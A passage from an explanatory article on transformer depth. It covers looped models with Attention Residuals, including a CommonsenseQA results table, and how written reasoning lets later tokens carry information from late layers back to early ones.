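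Fan and colleagues built the connection into their model permanently, which allowed it to solve the grid task that a standard transformer could not solve. But the lowest layer at each token then cannot run until the highest layer has finished at the previous token, so the model can no longer process all the tokens of a text at once during training.

### Running the layers again

Looped models avoid most of this delay. They process all tokens through the stack together, then send the results through the same layers again. On the second pass, the first layer can attend to the last layer's first-pass outputs at earlier tokens. Facts stored in the early layers also become available again. Four passes through 12 layers allow up to 48 sequential layer computations, although the first pass is as limited as before.

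Peng and Decker (2026), in *What Survives a Loop?*, combined loops with Attention Residuals. They trained small 12-layer models on 3 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on CommonsenseQA. Some models predicted the next token, while others filled in hidden words and could read the text in both directions. In the looped version with Attention Residuals, a step could weigh the individual outputs from the current pass and one total from each completed pass. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

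| Model | Connections | One pass | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | Standard | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Next-token | Attention Residuals | 41.4 | 46.4 |
| Bidirectional | Standard | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Bidirectional | Attention Residuals | 41.0 | 45.7 |

In the next-token models, looping added four to five points. Attention Residuals made no difference with one pass and added less than one point with four passes (12 of the 1,241 questions). The bidirectional models gained about nine or ten points from Attention Residuals. This may be because they learned only from the hidden words, which gave them fewer predictions to learn from, so a design that speeds up training would help them more.

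Looping also quadruples the computation per question. The experiment included no ordinary 48-layer model, so it can't show whether the improvement came from reusing the same layers or from the extra computation. Larger looped models have since appeared, such as *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), whose stack has 36 attention and 36 feed-forward steps.

### Written reasoning as a way back down

Ordinary models already have a route from the last layer to the first, because each token they generate becomes part of their input. Suppose a model answers the question about "Imagine" by first writing "The performer is John Lennon." Its late layers raise the probability of "John" and then of "Lennon". Once those tokens are part of the input, even the first layer can use the name when processing later tokens, so the model can start looking up his wife in its earliest layers.

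This route carries little information at each step. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the state behind that choice has thousands of numbers. The lower layers can't access anything in the state that the token doesn't express. But the model can use the route again with each token it writes, so a 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens can apply up to 3,200 layers in sequence.

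This may be why Hu and colleagues' reasoning models showed no greater effective depth than other models. Yandex found that models generally did better on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when the worked examples in the prompt contained longer reasoning, though the effect varied between models.

Written reasoning also makes benchmark gains harder to interpret. In the *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* trials, scores improved on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, but the models wrote out their reasoning on both tests. Attention Residuals might have helped the models integrate context within each forward pass, or just made each written step more reliable. Two-step questions that the model must answer immediately, with a single token, would better distinguish these possibilities.
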